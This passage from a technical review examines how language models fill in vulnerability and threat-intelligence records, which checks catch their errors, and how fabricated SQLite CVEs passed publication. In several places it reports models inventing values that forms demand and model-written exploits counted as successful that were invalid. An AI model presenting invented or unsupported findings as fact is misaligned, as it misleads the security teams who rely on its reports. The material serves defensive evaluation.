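Other language models assigned most of these labels, so the exact shares are uncertain, but invented details seem to be rare. The main error was treating something the report mentioned as something the attacker had used in this attack. Searching the report for the extracted text would not catch that error, because the text is there.

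### Newer models on logs and links

In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) counted what three fairly recent models omitted and what they wrongly added. Two of the tasks used logs from malware running on an isolated test computer. For the third task, they gave the models analysts' findings on four intrusions and asked for a STIX file.

| Task | Model | Correct | Wrong | Missed |
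|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators from logs | Claude Opus 4.8 | 365 | 105 | 1,107 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 363 | 145 | 1,109 |
| | GLM 5.2 | 461 | 451 | 1,011 |
| Techniques from logs | Claude Opus 4.8 | 227 | 161 | 27 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 201 | 102 | 53 |
| | GLM 5.2 | 186 | 74 | 68 |
| Links from findings | Claude Opus 4.8 | 34 | 14 | 4 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 38 | 29 | 0 |
| | GLM 5.2 | 38 | 35 | 0 |

The models missed about 70% to 75% of the indicators. A log can contain thousands of events, and the models read each log in a single pass. They picked out values that looked malicious and overlooked ordinary-looking ones, such as files in legitimate software folders that the malware had changed. To recognise such a file as an indicator, a model has to trace it back to whatever changed it. Models probably miss a smaller share of the indicators in long prose reports, which are easier to read than raw logs.

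The models missed far fewer techniques. All three missed masquerading (disguising something malicious as harmless), which analysts had labelled in 21 logs. If Opus missed it every time, masquerading accounts for 21 of its 27 omissions. A prompt that asks specifically about masquerading might prevent many of these omissions.

The newer models made the same kind of linking error as AZERG. Their files were valid STIX and contained every technique and indicator from the findings, but between 29% and 48% of the links were wrong. For example, models linked one program's hash to other programs as well. *Evaluating Open-Weight LLMs for Generating Structured Threat Information for Autonomous Vehicle Vulnerabilities* (2026) also reports that relationships are harder for models than objects. Dividing the work among several agents helped some models find objects but did not consistently improve their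 links.

Different papers' scores for links are hard to compare because each paper can use its own rule for matching a model's output to the reference. Hakim and Song (2026), in *Ranked by the Matcher*, give the example of a model that writes "APT29 uses Cobalt Strike" when the reference has "APT29 deployed Cobalt Strike Beacon", which one study might count as correct and another as an error. When they scored the same predictions under different matching rules, F1 ranged from 16% to 70%. Only five of the 12 publications they examined describe their rule well enough for someone else to apply it.

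The reference links contain errors too. Das and colleagues had two researchers check 25 reports from their hand-built collection, and the review changed or removed 13% of the object types, 23% of the technique mappings and 25% of the links. The reviewers judged only what was already in each record, removing 71 of the 677 links and adding none. Any link the original annotators missed is therefore still missing, and a model that finds it will be marked wrong and lose precision.

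## What format checks and rule-based validators catch

A validator accepts or rejects a record by fixed rules, without using a language model. It is cheap to run and gives the same answer every time. Each rule looks only at certain inputs, so it is also easy to predict which errors will get past it:

| Check | Input | Rule | Catches | Lets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | The record alone | Required fields are present and values have a legal form | Missing fields, misspelled ratings | Wrong values with a legal form |
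| Recomputation | CVSS vector and score | The formula turns this vector into this score | Arithmetic errors | A wrong vector with a matching score |
| Registry lookup | An identifier and an official list | The entry exists and is current | Invented identifiers, weakness types and products | A real entry that belongs to something else |
| Cross-field rules | Two or more fields | The values can all be true together | Contradictions | Wrong values that agree with each other |

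### The official record format

A schema is a machine-readable list of the fields a record may contain and the values each field may have. CNAs publish their records through a system called CVE Services, and the CVE Program's *cve-schema* defines the format that this system uses. The format consists of rules for JSON, a kind of text file that stores data as named fields. Some of the rules are strict about form, but none of them tests whether a value is true:

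| Field | Rule | Fails | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE identifier | "CVE", a four-digit year, then 4 to 19 digits | CVE-21-44228 | CVE-9999-0000 |
| Weakness type | "CWE-" and a number that does not start with zero | CWE-079 | CWE-99999 |
| Date | A day that exists in the calendar | 29 February 2023 | 1 January 2999 |
| Affected products | At least one | An empty list | The wrong product |

A validator for this format also rejects duplicate items in a list and most undefined fields, so a model cannot add its own "severity_reason" field. The CVE Program asks CNAs for a product, a version, a problem type, a description and a reference, but the format lets a CNA leave out versions if it gives a default status, which can be "unknown".

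Even weak models seldom break rules like these. Dixit and colleagues tested a small model on 2,000 records, and before fine-tuning it wrote readable JSON 99.7% of the time. Eleven of the readable answers had no scope or an invalid rating, such as an availability impact of "CRITICAL", and 45 of the 2,000 answers had no valid severity label. A schema check would therefore have accepted about 97% of the answers, although only 2.4% of the vectors matched the NVD's.

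Better models have a smaller gap between valid and correct output, but the gap remains. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to extract facts from passages of text into a set format. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, fitted the schema 99.3% of the time but got only 79.8% of the values and 46.9% of whole records exactly right. The scoring was strict, counting "United States" as wrong where the reference had "American", and the researchers switched reasoning off wherever they could. Long records are harder. *ExtractBench* (2026), which tests extraction from PDF documents, reports one subject area where 90% of the output was valid but only 12.5% passed.

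### Blocking illegal values during writing

Instead of rejecting a malformed record afterwards, software can prevent a model from writing one. This technique, called constrained decoding, relies on the fact that a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
2. The software works out from the schema, and from the text so far, which tokens are legal at this point.
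3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100% again.
5. It picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

Suppose a model has to rate attack complexity, for which CVSS 3.1 allows only "low" and "high". "Medium" was legal in version 2, so a model may well have seen it in its training data:

| Next word | Before | After |
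|---|---|---|
| Low | 55% | 79% |
| Medium | 25% | 0% |
| High | 15% | 21% |
| Anything else | 5% | 0% |

The software can work out in advance which tokens the schema allows at each point. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this adds negligible delay to each step, but in practice the delay depends on the software. Chavan (2026) measured two popular programs in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*. XGrammar prepared a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds, while Outlines took between two and five seconds on average and made most of the models about 10% slower.

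Chavan tested five small models on 14 tasks. Between 79% and 100% of their output fitted the schema without constraints, and all of it did with them. Two models had written prices on a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", and they got every price right once the constraints allowed only numbers. But constraints didn't help when a model had misunderstood the task. One task needed a web search and an email, and the smallest model requested only the search. This answer was valid because the schema required only one action. Another model included both actions, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

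### Do constraints make the content worse?

In *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), a strict schema raised the share of valid output from 61.5% to 100% across three models with fewer than three billion parameters, but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. However, many of the correct answers produced without the schema were in malformed records that no program could have used. The share of answers that were both correct and usable fell from 12.0% to 11.0%.

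In Ray's other main test, a small model turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid, both with instructions in the prompt alone and with an enforced schema, but enforcing the schema lowered the share that were correct from 91.5% to 48.0%. One entry was for 180 minutes when the user had asked for 30.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Constrained Decoding*. They tested models with up to 32 billion parameters on maths and letter puzzles. When the prompt and the required format stayed the same, constraints maintained or improved accuracy. Rules about the content of an answer, such as "exactly four letters", helped more than rules about its format.

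They also give a proof, which the attack complexity example illustrates. Removing illegal words raised the probability of both legal ones, so the correct one became more likely. The proof assumes that the schema allows the correct answer and that the model has done the same reasoning beforehand. A schema with no room for reasoning breaks the second assumption, which may be why some earlier studies found large losses.

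Token blocking is an unlikely cause of Ray's calendar result, because every entry was already valid without constraints, and blocking illegal tokens cannot change an answer that contains none. Something else probably differed between the two runs, such as the prompt or a stricter rule about spacing or the order of fields. All but two of the 104 errors were in the duration alone, which also suggests a problem with one field rather than a general loss of ability.

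This is little help to a team whose software has the same problem. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports that constraints raised one model's accuracy from 0% to 75% but cut the first-attempt accuracy of a much larger one, Hermes-4-405B, from 92.5% to 35.0%. A team should test its own model with and without constraints. Ray, like Nguyen's team, favours letting the model reason in ordinary text first and applying the schema only to the final record.

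Constrained decoding can also hide errors, which accuracy figures don't show. If a model rates attack complexity as "medium", a schema check catches the invalid value, which is a sign that the model handled the field badly. With constrained decoding, the same model writes "low" or "high", and the answer passes the check even if it's wrong. In Ray's main test, constrained decoding raised the share of answers that were valid but wrong from 49.5% to 88.9%.

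### Required fields and invented values

A schema can also cause errors by requiring a value that the source doesn't contain. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, showed 13 models a social media post with thousands of likes and hundreds of replies, but not the text of any reply. He then asked what people were saying about it. This table shows how often the models made up an answer:

| Model | In prose | Form with an "insufficient evidence" option | Form without that option |
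|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 could clearly detect the missing replies, because it nearly always reported them in prose. When the form left no room to report them, it invented an answer every time. Haiku avoided inventing anything in the last column only by refusing to fill in the form, which would stop an automated system.

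Telling models not to infer what people felt doesn't reliably stop them. When Usman gave six models this instruction, four still filled in the required fields as before. The type of field mattered more. In a similar test with support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 cases, where it had to choose from a list. It never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in a text field.

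Each of the eight CVSS ratings is chosen from a list, and none of the lists includes "unknown". A team can add that option to the schema its model uses and hold back any vector that contains it until someone has chosen a legal value. GPT-5.5 and Opus would probably use the option. The open-weight models mostly did not use it, so a team that runs one of them should first test the model on descriptions with the relevant facts removed.

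Some teams instead tell the model to fill the gap. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, instructs models to use the first permitted option when they cannot find a required value. With the CVSS options in the order Dixit's team listed them, this rule would give a flaw with no useful description three impact ratings of "none" and a score of 0.

Lists have a similar problem. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, gave eight open-weight models 558 documents, such as emails and job advertisements, and asked for every item of a certain kind. Some schemas required more items than the document contained:

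| Instruction about length | Lists with too many items |
|---|---|
| None | 34.5% |
| Minimum shown in the prompt | 55.4% |
| Minimum enforced by constrained decoding | 90.1% |
| Minimum enforced, but "N/A" allowed | 51.0% |

Most of the extra items were real text from the document that didn't belong in the list, such as an email's sign-off. Telling the models in the prompt that fewer items were acceptable removed the effect on average, but the models then missed 24% of the true items instead of 17%.

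Requiring even one item in a list can introduce errors. When a document contained nothing relevant, models still listed something 35% of the time with no minimum and 82% when a minimum of one was enforced. The CVE format sets this minimum for several optional lists, including workarounds and solutions. If an advisory mentions no workaround, the correct record omits the whole list, and the model's instructions need to make clear that omitting it is allowed.

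Automatic retries make the problem worse. Many libraries send a rejected answer back to the model with the validator's error message. Barali and Paudel found that when lists were rejected for being too short, one such retry raised the share with too many items from 10% to 69% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 14% to 78% for the much larger Kimi K3. A retry makes sense for a malformed vector, where the model probably has the information and wrote it badly. If a value is missing, it is safer to leave the field empty or ask a person.

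### Recalculating the score

CVSS scores follow exactly from the vector, so a program can check them with no knowledge of the vulnerability. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the formula, and the specification from FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, gives the weights. In Log4Shell's vector, network access, no privileges and no user interaction each have a weight of 0.85, low complexity has 0.77, and each high impact has 0.56. The calculation has five steps:

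1. Ease of attack: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
2. Combined losses: 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.915
3. Impact when the scope is changed: 7.52 × (0.915 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.915 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 6.05
4. Total: 1.08 × (6.05 + 3.89) = 10.73
5. Scores cannot exceed 10, so the result is 10.0.

If the scope were unchanged, the impact would be 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87. The total would be 9.76 with no multiplier, and the score would be 9.8 because CVSS always rounds up to one decimal place.

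Feng and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and the largest Llama model both gave Log4Shell's vector an incorrect score of 9.8. DeepSeek-R1 relied on a score supposedly recalled from the official calculator, and Llama used a made-up weight for scope. Both models had the right ratings, so recalculating the score from those ratings would correct the error.

The check also raises very few false alarms. Dixit and her co-authors ran their own calculator on 86,870 NVD records and got the published score every time. A programmer has to follow NVD's rounding rule, which rounds 4.02 up to 4.1, because ordinary rounding would give 4.0.

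How often the check finds a mismatch depends on the model. Before fine-tuning, the Stanford model's score matched its own vector in only 3.4% of cases, and its severity label matched its score in 37.0%. After fine-tuning, the score matched the vector 99.8% of the time, but more than half of the vectors still differed from the NVD's. For a model this consistent, a matching score is almost no evidence that the vector is right.

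Making severity scores consistent with their vectors can make the scores less accurate on average. Calculating the untuned model's scores from its vectors put more flaws in the right severity band but raised its average score error by half a point.

The published counts suggest that scores of 0 may explain the increase in the average error. Only 1,787 of the 2,000 records had a calculated score in one of the four severity bands. About 17 of the others had unreadable or illegal answers. The remaining 196 or so presumably scored 0, which happens only if all three impacts are "none". If the NVD gave those flaws typical scores of around 7, the zeros would account for roughly all of the increase. A validator can easily catch these cases by rejecting any vector with no impact, because a flaw that harms nothing doesn't need a CVE record.

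Different vectors can also have the same score. A flaw with an unchanged scope and the most severe exploitability ratings scores 9.1 if the attacker can read and alter everything but not disrupt the service. It also scores 9.1 if the attacker can read everything and disrupt the service but not alter anything. If a model confuses the two vectors, its output will pass recalculation and even a comparison with the correct score.

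### Checking whether an entry exists

CWE-99999 is correctly formatted, but a program that looks it up in the CWE list will find no entry. Programs can also look up CVE identifiers, products in the CPE dictionary, packages in public registries and attack techniques in MITRE ATT&CK.

A lookup needs to check a CVE identifier's status as well as its existence, because an identifier can be reserved, published or rejected, as the CVE Program explains in its guide for CNAs. If a model cites a reserved identifier, there may be no public record to compare it with, and if it cites a rejected one, it is relying on an entry that the programme has withdrawn. The lookup also needs an up-to-date copy of the list, or it will flag new entries as invented.

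Some weakness types are real but too broad, so a validator needs a rule for handling them. A warning is more useful for types that MITRE discourages, and a rejection for types it prohibits. A validator that rejected both would reject the official record of Log4Shell, one of the best-known flaws, because two of the three types Apache lists for it are discouraged.

Product names are the hardest to look up because the CPE dictionary is incomplete. If a model writes "larkfield" for a company listed as "larkfield_systems", the lookup rightly fails, but it fails in the same way for a correct name that NIST has not added yet. A missing CPE name should therefore go to a person or to a search for similar names. For open-source software, using a package URL avoids much of the wait for NIST to add a name.

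Lookups are much better at detecting invented identifiers than real ones used incorrectly. CVE-2021-45046, for example, identifies a follow-up flaw to Log4Shell in the same library. If a model puts it in a record about the original flaw, every lookup will succeed. CISA's data on Log4Shell, which the public database GCVE reproduces, list the same three weakness types as Apache. All three exist, so a lookup can't help someone choose one. A lookup also can't reveal that a published entry is itself false, as with some fabricated entries about the database program SQLite.

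Constrained decoding can enforce some of these lists while the model generates a record. If the schema contains only the 842 weakness types that MITRE permits, the model cannot output a type outside that list, though it can still output the wrong one.

### Comparing one field with another

Some of the most useful cross-field rules apply to version ranges. A range has to start before it ends, and two ranges must not give the same version different statuses. The CVE Program's method for reading a record uses the first entry that matches a version and ignores the rest. If one entry marks version 4.1.3 as affected and a later one marks it as safe, a scanner that follows this method won't detect the contradiction, so a validator has to check for it.

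To compare versions, a program needs the supplier's numbering rules. The range of versions affected by Log4Shell starts at 2.0-beta9, which came before 2.0, and a program that can process only numbers cannot place it in order. The CVE format has a field for the numbering system, but it permits the value "custom", which doesn't identify the system. The CVE Program advises against using that value.

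A range can also contain changes of status. For Log4Shell, the status has to change to "unaffected" at 2.3.1, which contains the fix, and back to "affected" at the next release without it. If a model records the first change but omits all the later ones, the numbers will still be in order and no entries will conflict, but a scanner will treat 2.14.1, a vulnerable version, as safe.

The default status applies to any version that the model leaves out of the record. If the default is "unknown", a scanner can report that the version's status is unknown. If the model has set it to "unaffected", the scanner will treat an omitted vulnerable version as safe. A strict validator could therefore accept "unaffected" as a default only when the source rules out the vulnerability in all other versions.

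Date rules are simple but easy to make too strict. A CNA cannot publish a record before reserving its identifier, and nobody can update a record before it exists. But a rule that the identifier must predate public disclosure would wrongly reject some valid records, because CNAs also assign identifiers to flaws that are already public. The year in the identifier is also not a reliable guide to when the flaw was discovered.

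In threat reports, a validator can check that every link in a STIX file connects two objects in the file and uses a relationship that the standard defines for them. Tests by Vasan's team showed that a file can pass this check and still contain many wrong links.

A more ambitious check compares the description with the CVSS vector. A program can look for words that suggest a rating and raise a warning if the vector doesn't match. For the RoboDK flaw, the description mentions only that the application may crash, but the Stanford model rated all three impacts as high. A rule that requires more than a crash for high confidentiality and integrity ratings would have caught this.

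Other descriptions from the same study show how such rules go wrong:

| Record | Wording | Likely rule | NVD's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0001 | A "local account" stays active | Local attack | Network |
| CVE-2024-0315 | "Remote file inclusion" | Network attack | Local |
| CVE-2024-0002 | An attacker uses a "privileged account" | High privileges | None |

For the first two records, the language model and all three word-count classifiers chose the rating in the third column. The rule would have confirmed their mistake because it relies on the same misleading words. These rules are therefore better used as warnings than as reasons to reject a record, and a vector that triggers no warning may still be wrong.

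A validator can also correctly flag a problem in an official record. If it compared Apache's description of Log4Shell with the version field, it would find that they conflict over version 2.15.0, but someone who knows the history of the fixes would have to decide what to do about it.

### A false record that passes

CVE-2024-10214 is the flaw that made Mattermost create two login sessions instead of one. This record combines the version ranges from its description with the fine-tuned Stanford model's answers:

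| Field | Value | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2024-10214 | Exists and is published | Pass |
| Affected versions | 9.5.0 to 9.5.9 and 9.11.0 to 9.11.1 | In order, with no overlap | Pass |
| Weakness type | CWE-287, improper authentication | Exists | Pass |
| CVSS vector | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H | Eight legal ratings | Pass |
| Score | 9.8 | Matches the vector | Pass |
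| Severity | Critical | Matches the score | Pass |
| Description | Two sessions after one login | No word that conflicts with the vector | Pass |

A strict validator might warn that CWE-287 is broad, but it would give the same warning about Log4Shell. The values are also consistent with each other, since a serious authentication flaw that anyone can exploit over a network would normally get a critical score.

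The NVD scored this flaw 3.5 and chose a different weakness type, CWE-303. All three impact ratings in the vector are too high by its assessment. If a team sorted its queue by severity, the 9.8 score would put a duplicate login session ahead of at least 86% of the 2024 flaws in the Stanford test.

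## Checking each claim against the evidence

The duplicate login session in Mattermost was a real flaw, but in July 2026 dozens of CVE records appeared for flaws that did not exist. Many were about SQLite, a small database program built into a large number of other programs.

### The SQLite entries

In *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, Berger (2026), a researcher at the software security company JFrog, reviewed 55 advisories that one new GitHub account had published. He concluded that 54 were invented and that one described a real bug with unverified details. He closely examined six SQLite entries, three with critical scores between 9.1 and 9.8 and three with high scores.

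The first record, NVD's *CVE-2026-51302 Detail* (2026), describes a use-after-free in SQLite 3.41, in which a program frees a piece of memory and then keeps using it. According to the record, `sqlite3ReleaseTempReg` freed the memory and `exprComputeOperands` went on reading it. JFrog's researchers downloaded the source code of that version and found no `exprComputeOperands`, which SQLite's developers added only in mid-2025. The code did contain `sqlite3ReleaseTempReg`, but that function frees no memory and only puts a number back on a list for reuse. The researchers then compiled the program and ran the advisory's proof of concept, the input meant to trigger the flaw, with a tool that detects memory errors, and it ran normally.

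The advisory for CVE-2026-51296 placed a similar flaw at lines 3555 and 3575 of `json.c`, but in version 3.41.0 that file is 2,706 lines long. The function is about 2,000 lines earlier than the advisory put it, and JFrog found no memory error in it.

A Linux maintainer had rejected this entry two days before JFrog published. Nair (2026) opened a Fedora ticket about it, *CVE-2026-51296 sqlite*, on 28 July, and Petr Khartskhaev closed the ticket less than five hours later. He found the cited lines in the newest version of SQLite, but the function returns immediately after freeing the memory, so it cannot use that memory again.

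Counting the lines in a file takes seconds, but no earlier stage required anyone to open the file. MITRE assigned the identifiers and published the records. In *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, Richard Hipp (2026), who created SQLite, said, when asked, that MITRE never tried to contact SQLite's developers. Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, explains that MITRE and most other CNAs that cover other people's code work on an "honor system". They trust the requester to have verified the flaw because they often lack the money or software to do it themselves.

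The later stages worked from the description. A severity rating measures how bad a flaw would be if the description were true, so a fluent account of a serious flaw gets a high score whether or not the flaw exists. Red Hat first gave CVE-2026-51302 a 10.0 and lowered it to 7.6 a day later, although the flaw did not exist. The Dutch national cyber security centre (NCSC-NL) also republished the entry, in *CVE-2026-51302* (2026). Looking up the identifier in a registry would not have revealed the problem, since the identifier was valid as soon as MITRE assigned it.

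It is less clear how far NIST itself was deceived. Berger writes that the NVD flagged the flaws as critical and that CISA agreed. But the NVD page had no NIST score on the day of publication, and NVD pages also display other organisations' scores. Three of the six entries did have a CPE name for version 3.41.0. The NVD normally adds these names during enrichment, so an analyst there may have worked on those three entries.

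The evidence that a language model wrote the advisories is weaker than the evidence that they are false, though authorship matters much less than the missing function to anyone deciding whether to patch. The evidence for a model's authorship rests partly on GPTZero, a program that estimates from the wording whether a text is machine-written. Such a program can be wrong, and it would also flag a true report that a model had translated. The mistakes, such as real function names attached to the wrong version, look like a model's, but a careless or malicious person could also make them.

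### Asking a model about flaws that don't exist

A model can't be relied on to notice a fake identifier by itself. In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to write an advisory for each of 100 real CVE identifiers and 100 fake ones generated by a script. ChatGPT flagged none of the fakes. A single evaluator judged 97 of the advisories for fake identifiers and 96 of those for real ones to be "reliable".

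"Reliable" here meant only that the text looked believable. Of the 100 advisories for real identifiers, 95 were completely different from the true description and none was close to it. When the researchers gave ChatGPT those advisories and asked for the identifiers, it returned the original identifier only once. When they did the same with the advisories for fake identifiers, 10 of the 100 answers were real identifiers that would have passed a registry lookup.

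ChatGPT also named the right identifier for 94 of 100 genuine advisories. However, the sample advisory in the paper includes its own identifier, so ChatGPT may only have had to copy it.

The researchers ran the experiment between April and June 2024 and don't name the model version, so the results are a poor guide to current models. The prompt also told ChatGPT to return the requested fields "without other text", which left little room to report that a record did not exist. Response formats like that made even GPT-5.5 invent answers in Usman's tests.

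No one seems to have repeated the experiment with a 2026 model. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) comes closest, testing 23 models on more than 60,000 made-up terms and names, such as "levamisole dermatitis". The newest model tested, Gemini 3.6 Flash, treated an invented term as real 6% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 42% of the time when asked what it meant. These rates may not apply to CVE numbers, which give a model no hint of a meaning to guess from. But a model is probably still more likely to accept an invented CVE number when the prompt assumes the flaw exists, as a request for the severity of CVE-2022-13790 does.

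Software package names are closer to security records. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated an earlier test on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, which invented package names at rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. The earlier test found rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones, so the worst models have improved a lot while the best have barely improved.

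### From a value to a supporting passage

A grounding check tests whether a value has support in the source, the code or some other evidence. A full check of a vulnerability record has five steps:

1. Attach a passage from the source to every value.
2. Check that the passage really is in the source.
3. Test whether the passage supports the value.
4. Check that the files and functions in the report exist in the version it names.
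5. Reproduce the flaw.

Suppose Larkfield's advisory for PaperQueue reads: "Versions 4.0.0 to 4.2.6 let any logged-in user read other people's documents. We fixed the flaw in 4.2.7. The long-term release, 4.1.9, already has the fix." A model fills in four fields and attaches a quotation where it can:

| Field | Value | Attached passage | In the advisory? | Supports the value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
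| First fixed version | 4.2.7 | "fixed the flaw in 4.2.7" | Yes | Yes |
| Privileges required | None | "any logged-in user" | Yes | No, a login is a privilege |
| Integrity | High | "read or alter" | No | – |
| Availability | None | – | – | No passage to test |

Ordinary software can fill in the fourth column with a text search. The search should ignore differences in spacing and quotation marks but match numbers exactly, because 4.2.6 and 4.2.7 differ by one character. Asking for quotations may lead a model to invent some, as it did for integrity here, but it is still worth doing because an invented quotation is much easier to catch than an invented rating.

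The availability rating shows a limit of the method. The advisory doesn't mention any disruption, and no single sentence can prove that something is absent. A team needs a separate rule for these values, such as accepting "none" only if a reviewer has read the whole advisory.

A search can help check values that a model should copy exactly, even without quotations. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026) tested models that write rules for spotting attacks in network traffic. Its automatic check looked for IP addresses that do not exist and CVE identifiers unrelated to the task, leaving subtler mistakes to human experts. When the prompt contained no proof of concept, almost no model had such errors in more than 10% of its rules. With proofs of concept, the share rose quickly, and nonexistent addresses were more common than unrelated identifiers. The study suggests that models had memorised the addresses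 from published rules.

The software should first confirm that a source is about the right vulnerability, because a quotation can be genuine and fully support a value yet come from a document about a different vulnerability. *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* (2025) tested a model with questions about 500 CVEs, each paired with information about a different CVE. The model often reasoned from the mismatched text.

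### Testing support automatically

A person or another model has to judge whether a quoted passage supports a claim, such as whether "any logged-in user" supports a rating of "none". A string search can only confirm that the text appears in the report. It would not have caught the error when a model reported a commit ID as the hash of a malicious file, because the commit ID was in the report. Whoever checks the passage should also see the full sentence and those around it, because an exact quotation can reverse the meaning of its source, as when "affected by this flaw" is taken from "4.1.9 is not affected by this flaw".

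Few error rates are available for automated checks of whether evidence supports a claim, and there seem to be none for security records. Monperrus (2026) asked models questions about his own life so that he could confidently identify false statements in their answers. He then used models as judges, and the best ones recognised the known fabrications with an F1 of 0.93.

A score like that can look much worse on real records. Imagine a checker that catches 93% of unsupported values and wrongly rejects 7% of supported ones. If half of the values in a test are unsupported, its F1 is 0.93. Now give it 1,000 values from a decent model, of which only 100 are unsupported:

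| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unsupported values | 93 | 7 |
| 900 supported values | 63 | 837 |

The checker's F1 falls to 0.73, and 40% of its rejections are false alarms. It is still useful because fewer than 1% of the values it accepts are unsupported, compared with 10% before checking. But someone has to review the 156 rejected values, and a team that planned for 100 would have too few reviewers.

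The best evidence from security work is indirect. CTI2TTP, which extracts attack techniques, ends with a support check that greatly improved its precision, but 18% of the techniques that passed the check were still wrong.

A claim can also be false even when the evidence supports it. *Minerva* (2026), a project that trains models for threat intelligence, instructs its judge to reject answers that add vendors, malware names or CVEs missing from the question, and not to grade correctness beyond the listed criteria. The SQLite records would have done well on a test like this because their descriptions matched the advisories, even though the advisories were false.

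### Files, functions and versions

For a vulnerability in open-source software, the code is better evidence than anybody's description of it. The six entries that Berger examined show how far simple lookups can go:

| Entry | Score | What the advisory claims | What the code contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302 | 9.8 | `exprComputeOperands` reads freed memory | No such function in 3.41 |
| CVE-2026-51297 | 8.8 | `jsonBlobEdit` reads freed memory | No such function in 3.41.0 |
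| CVE-2026-51296 | 7.5 | The error is at lines 3555 and 3575 | The file ends at line 2706 |
| CVE-2026-51303 | 9.8 | Version 3.51.3 fixed the flaw | No change to the relevant file in that version |
| CVE-2026-51300 | 9.1 | The error is at lines 1012 and 1026 | A comment and a request for memory |
| CVE-2026-51304 | 7.5 | The program reads a list after deleting it | The program clears its pointer to the list at once |

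A program that searches for function names and line numbers would expose the first three. Comparing two releases would expose CVE-2026-51303. The last two cite lines or functions that exist, so checking them requires reading the code.

These checks work only if they search the right version of the code. The developers added `exprComputeOperands` and `jsonBlobEdit` later, and Khartskhaev found the cited lines of `json.c` in the newest release, so a tool that searched only the latest code would have passed all of the first three entries. A tool could also reject a real flaw because an honest reporter wrote down the wrong version number. Khartskhaev sensibly guarded against this by also reading the version that the reporter had apparently meant.

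A model with access to the code can do some of the reading. The Linux company SUSE told Hipp that it had run many of the SQLite entries through Claude, which concluded that they were "fabricated". That is encouraging, but nobody has reported how Claude judged a comparable set of genuine entries, and a checker that called every entry fabricated would have produced the same result.

MINT (Maintainer-INformed Triage) is an attempt to turn lookups like these into a tool for open-source projects. Jessy Ayala, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, presented it at the CVE Program's forum on 30 July. MINT checks whether the files, functions and other artifacts in a report exist in the project. It then assesses the report's quality and claimed severity against the project's security policy, and writes a summary for a maintainer, who makes the decision. In *MINT*, Ayala describes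 the goal as early triage rather than a deep search for vulnerabilities.

The tool is still in development, and there are no published figures for how many false reports it stops or how many real ones it wrongly marks down. Judging by the SQLite entries, it should catch the crudest inventions if it checks the version in the report. It may catch fewer over time. Participants at the forum noted that obvious "slop" was disappearing and that wrong reports now often look professional, and a model that can read the repository can use real function names instead of inventing them.

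Maintainers may also need the most help with reports they now tend not to follow up on. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) studied 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects and found that maintainers did more to validate reports people had written with AI help, but followed up less on bugs AI had discovered.

JFrog also treated the SQLite entries' absence from SQLite's official list of vulnerabilities as evidence against them. Such an absence is a reasonable warning sign when a project keeps a careful list, but weak evidence otherwise. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) cites research showing that developers fix a substantial fraction of real vulnerabilities without any public notice. The survey adds that a model can present one of these unannounced fixes as a new discovery, and there may be no public record to contradict it.

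### Reproducing the flaw

The strongest check on a reported flaw is to trigger it. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested eight models on five deliberately vulnerable applications and on samples of code. The models raised so many false alarms that, according to the study, their findings need to be confirmed by a fixed program rather than by a model's own judgement.

A proof of concept needs checking as well. SecHub's *Hacking using AI-written exploits* describes a 2026 study in which people examined model-written attacks that had been counted as successful and found 71.5% of them invalid. SecHub doesn't name the study, so the figure is unconfirmed. A script can appear to succeed by printing "exploit successful" without touching the vulnerable code, or by crashing the program for an unrelated reason. A better test runs the same input on the vulnerable and fixed versions,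 and requires the vulnerable one to fail in the named function and the fixed one not to fail at all.

A failed reproduction is harder to interpret than a successful one. Three of the six SQLite proofs of concept ran without error. The other three were malformed, so SQLite rejected them before reaching the supposedly vulnerable code. Those three showed that the reporter had not demonstrated a vulnerability, but only the source code showed that none existed. A real flaw can also fail to appear because the tester has a different operating system or setting.

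Reproduction confirms some fields better than others. If an attack works without an account, the privileges required are "none". A successful attack doesn't show which other versions are affected unless the tester runs it on each of them. Nobody can rerun the intrusion in a threat report, so most of those records have to rely on passages from the source text.

### Looking for what is missing

None of these steps finds an omission, because each starts with a value already in the record. In the PaperQueue example, the model could correct all four fields and still leave out the sentence about 4.1.9. Everyone using that release would then get a false alarm.

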